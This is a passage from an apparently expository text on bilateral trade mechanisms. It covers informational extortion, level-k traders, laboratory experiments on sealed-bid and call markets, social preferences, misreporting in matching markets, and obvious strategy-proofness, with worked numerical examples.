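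The flexible price has a guarantee because each eager trader can secure at least $20 without spending anything on the contest over information. The $100 buyer can accept whatever price she is offered, and the $0 seller can ask $20, which both types of buyer accept. If each trader is eager with probability p, together they expect at least 40p dollars. The best dominant-strategy mechanism yields 25p + 75p² dollars.

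| Probability that each trader is eager | First-best gains | Dominant strategies | Guarantee of the flexible price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.60 | $3.25 | $4.00 |
| 20% | $10.40 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 50% | $35.00 | $31.25 | $20.00 |

The flexible price is better only if both eager types are rare, which here means below 20 percent. Most worthwhile trades are then between an eager and a reluctant trader. Many of these trades must fail under dominant strategies. If they all took place, two eager traders who met would each have to receive at least $80, or $160 together, but their trade provides only $100.

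In Carroll's worst case, a trader must pay to stop the release of information that would hurt him or her, which Carroll calls informational extortion. The buyer and the seller each pay just enough to avoid the situation that is worst for them, so each ends up with the payoff of that situation. Traders paying to spy on each other does less damage, because if both knew everything, they could make every worthwhile trade.

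Carroll assumes that traders have correct beliefs about the contest over information. Without that assumption, the argument for dominant strategies would be trivial. A trader might expect to learn the other's type for free and then be charged a million dollars, and only a mechanism that makes the information useless would prevent such losses.

### Traders who think only a step or two ahead

In experiments, people who face an unfamiliar game seldom work out its equilibrium. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, models traders who choose the best reply to what they expect of the other trader. A level-1 trader expects a completely random offer, and a level-2 trader expects to meet a level-1 trader. Most people in experiments are at the lowest two or three levels.

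In the split-the-difference double auction with values and costs uniform on [0, 1], a level-1 buyer expects asks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so he bids 2v/3 when his value is v. A level-1 seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/3. Both shade their offers more than in the linear equilibrium, and they trade only if v − c is at least 1/2. This happens with probability 1/8, and the average gap is then 2/3, so expected gains are 1/12, half of the first best. (Crawford's paper gives 1/24.) Level-2 traders overestimate how much the others shade and make more generous offers. They trade when the gap is above about 1/6 and secure about 92 percent of the first-best gains, compared with 84 percent in the second best.

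The second best limits what traders can achieve in equilibrium, and these traders are not in equilibrium. The revelation principle also fails for this reason. Level-1 traders do much better than in the auction if they report to a coordinator who makes the linear equilibrium's offers for them. They expect reports spread evenly between 0 and 1, as honest traders would send, so they report honestly and get 84 percent of the possible gains from trade. Level-2 traders do slightly worse with the coordinator than in the auction.

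The designer can also help level-1 traders by restricting their offers. If the auction bans asks below 1/4 and bids above 3/4, and traders expect random offers within the permitted range, they choose the offers of the linear equilibrium. Crawford knows of no direct evidence that people adjust their expectations to the permitted range.

Under most other priors, honest reports are not distributed like random ones. A designer who can't observe how far each trader thinks ahead must then make honesty best both for level-1 traders, who expect uniform reports, and for higher-level traders, who expect the true distribution. Crawford concludes that only posted prices, fixed or random, can do this. He also finds that a fixed price is better than a random one, and that the best price doesn't depend on how many traders are at each level.

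The proof assumes that a buyer's expected payment changes with her report at the same rate under both beliefs. That need not be true when the payment depends on the seller's report, so two sets of beliefs may leave room for other mechanisms. Crawford's conclusion is safer if the designer has to allow for many kinds of reasoning. If honesty must be best whatever the traders expect, only posted prices remain, by Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem.

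The best posted price still depends on the distribution of values and costs. Crawford points to a continuous-time auction by Čopič and Ponsatí in which the auctioneer reveals offers only once they are compatible. The designer can write its rules without a prior, but because the auction can reproduce any posted price, the rules alone don't lead the traders to the best one.

### Sealed bids in the laboratory

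In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter report eight experiments on sealed-bid bargaining between two people. The subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their offers were broadly similar to those in the linear equilibrium, although the mechanism also has much less efficient equilibria.

*Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports closer agreement with theory in two experiments where the equilibrium involved a lot of shading. Each subject bargained for 50 rounds, and individual bids and asks matched the Chatterjee-Samuelson equilibrium well. These subjects had time to learn, whereas Crawford's model is meant for first encounters, which are closer to the situation of a person who sells one house in a decade.

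Cason and Friedman (1997), in *Price Formation in Single Call Markets*, studied auctions in which all bids and asks arrive together and trade takes place at one price. Subjects received new random values and costs in every period, and some played against computers that followed the equilibrium strategy. The results supported several theoretical predictions, especially when subjects played against the computers. In theory, when a pricing rule makes buyers' bids more likely to set the price, buyers should bid further below their values and sellers should ask closer to their costs. Subjects responded less than predicted when the experimenters changed the pricing rule.

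Subjects also shaded less than predicted, and experienced subjects in particular revealed more of their values and costs. This is reassuring for the efficiency of call markets, since even equilibrium shading loses little surplus when there are several traders on each side. It is less reassuring for a designer who relies on the exact equilibrium, for instance to calculate payments that balance only if everyone plays it.

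Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) ran double auctions in which traders could both buy and sell, and the gains from trade varied widely from period to period. The markets were more efficient when the potential gains were large. McAfee observed that fixed prices lose the largest share of the potential gains when there is little to gain, and the same seems to hold for double auctions.

### Traders who care about each other's payoffs

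Honesty can be a dominant strategy for selfish traders but a poor choice for generous or spiteful ones. In the second best with threshold payments, the buyer pays c + 1/4 and the seller receives v − 1/4. If v = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the buyer pays 0.35 whether she reports 0.8 or 1, but the higher report raises the seller's receipts from 0.55 to 0.75. A report of 0.35 would cut them to 0.10. Neither lie changes the buyer's own payoff, so a little sympathy for the seller is enough to make her overreport, and a little resentment to make her underreport.

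"Robust mechanism design and social preferences" (Bierbrauer, Ockenfels, Pollak and Rückert, 2017) compares mechanisms that are optimal for selfish traders with mechanisms in which an honest trader's payoff doesn't depend on the other's report. Under the second kind, a lie can neither help nor hurt an honest trader, so generosity and spite give nobody a reason to lie. In the paper's laboratory experiments, which included bilateral trade, behaviour was closer to what the designer intended under these mechanisms than under the standard ones. However, the extra requirement restricts the designer's choice, so she may do worse if traders turn out to be selfish.

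A posted price limits this problem but does not remove it. A buyer cannot change what the seller receives when they trade, but she can still decide whether they trade. With a value of 0.45 and a price of 0.5, she could give up 0.05 so that a seller with a cost of 0.1 gains 0.4. This would raise total gains, although she would not be following her dominant strategy. A spiteful buyer could refuse a purchase she wants, but she would lose her own gain from it.

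### Misreporting when honesty is best

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, because the winner pays the second-highest bid, but people in laboratory experiments often bid more. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that prices in their second-price auctions averaged about 11 percent higher than truthful bids would have produced.

Spite may explain part of this overbidding, since a bidder who expects to lose can raise the price the winner pays. Bidders may also overbid because the mistake rarely costs them anything. A bidder with a value of $10 who bids $11 loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between $10 and $11, and then at most $1. Otherwise the overbid changes nothing for her, and winning at a good price may convince her that bidding high is sensible.

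Mistakes also occur when much more is at stake. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes, which uses student-proposing deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. The scholarship carried no conditions, so an applicant who reported their preferences truthfully would rank the funded place higher. Nearly a fifth of the applicants who faced this choice ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one.

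Most misreporting is harder to detect, because researchers don't know the applicants' true preferences. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek avoided this problem by giving 1,714 American medical students a matching task for money just after they had taken part in the national residency match, which uses a very similar procedure. The task assigned the students their preferences, and reporting them truthfully was the best strategy, but 23 percent misreported.

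Some of these mistakes do no harm. An applicant who leaves out a scholarship he had no chance of getting gets the same result. In the Israeli data, weaker applicants were more likely to misreport, which suggests that many of them had given up on places they expected to be refused. But an applicant who misjudges his chances can lose a place he would have got by reporting truthfully, which is the mistake that dominant strategies are supposed to prevent.

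The evidence also weakens welfare estimates from school choice that treat submitted lists as true preferences. If a fifth of applicants misreport, an assignment that looks efficient according to the lists may not be. A Bayesian rule wouldn't necessarily do better, because people would have to predict what others will do as well as understand the rules.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Experiments show that people behave differently in mechanisms that the revelation principle treats as equivalent. In experiments from 1987, bidders who overbid in sealed second-price auctions soon stopped when the price instead rose until only one bidder was left, although the best strategy in both formats is to bid up to one's value.

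Shengwu Li explained the difference in 2017 with a stronger condition, obvious strategy-proofness. Honesty is obviously dominant if, for every alternative strategy, the worst possible outcome of honesty from the first point where the two differ is at least as good as the best possible outcome of the alternative. So a person can see that honesty is best without working through what the others might do.

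Suppose a bidder values a good at $10. In a sealed second-price auction, an honest bid may win her nothing, and a bid of $12 may win the good for $1. To see why the honest bid is still better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. In a rising auction, she only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. Leaving gives her nothing, staying until the price reaches $10 can't make her worse off than that, and staying past $10 can't make her better off.

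Posted prices pass the same test. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who accepts a price of 0.5 gains 0.3 if the seller also accepts and nothing otherwise, while refusing always gives her nothing. A buyer with a value of 0.4 can only lose by accepting.

Whether honesty is obviously dominant depends on how a mechanism is presented as well as on its outcomes. In Čopič and Ponsatí's midpoint rule, under which trade has probability v − c, honesty is dominant but not obviously dominant. A buyer with a value of 0.8 may get nothing from an honest report, while a report of 0.9 would give her 0.315 on average if the seller reported 0. If the designer instead draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, announces it and asks both traders whether they accept, their expected payoffs are the same, but honesty is obviously dominant. Honesty is also obviously dominant in a double auction with two clocks, such as the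 clock version of McAfee's rule for traders with one unit each, but not in the version with sealed reports.

Deferred acceptance is usually not obviously strategy-proof, because the worst outcome from being honest can be worse than the best outcome from lying. Consider a doctor who ranks hospital Y first, X second and Z third, and doesn't know how they rank her. If she lists them honestly, Y and X may both reject her and leave her at Z. If she lists X first, she may get X. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, since in that case X would also have accepted her after Y rejected her, but she has to understand the procedure to know that.

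Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that asking the questions one at a time does not solve the problem in general, because for some hospital rankings no way of running a stable matching mechanism makes honesty obviously dominant for the doctors. It does work in some cases, such as when all hospitals rank the doctors alike and the doctors can choose jobs in that order.

Li tested this kind of procedure in the laboratory, using random priority. Some groups submitted complete rankings, and a computer assigned the prizes in order of priority. In other groups, each person chose from the remaining prizes when their turn came. Theory predicts the same outcome under both procedures, but about a third of the games with submitted rankings ended differently from the prediction, compared with fewer than a tenth of those in which people took turns. Districts that assign school places by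 lottery alone could have families take turns, but with thousands of families this would take much longer than collecting lists.

Letting people watch each other choose can help them understand a mechanism, but it can also mean that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If bidders in a second-price auction announce their bids in turn, the last one could plan to bid nothing if the first bids $12, and $100 otherwise. A first bidder with a value of $10 could then do better by bidding $12 than by bidding honestly. Such a plan would be odd, since it goes against the last bidder's own interest, but a dominant strategy must be best even against odd plans.

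A simple mechanism isn't always the best choice for people who find strategy difficult. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, show that a designer can sometimes do better with a more complicated mechanism, however participants resolve their confusion, even though the designer can't predict what they will do.

Myerson's example shows how this can happen. Under a posted price of $80, sellers who value the good at $0 and at $80 both sell to the $100 buyer, and nobody sells to the $20 buyer, so the gains average $30. If the designer instead lets the seller choose between $20 and $80, a seller whose value is $80 has no reason to ask $20. A seller whose value is $0 has no dominant strategy, because his best price depends on how likely he thinks each type of buyer is. If he asks $80, the outcome is the same as under the posted price. If he asks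 $20, he also sells to the $20 buyer, and average gains rise to $35. Börgers and colleagues would therefore say that the flexible price dominates the posted price of $80, even though it doesn't give every seller a dominant strategy.
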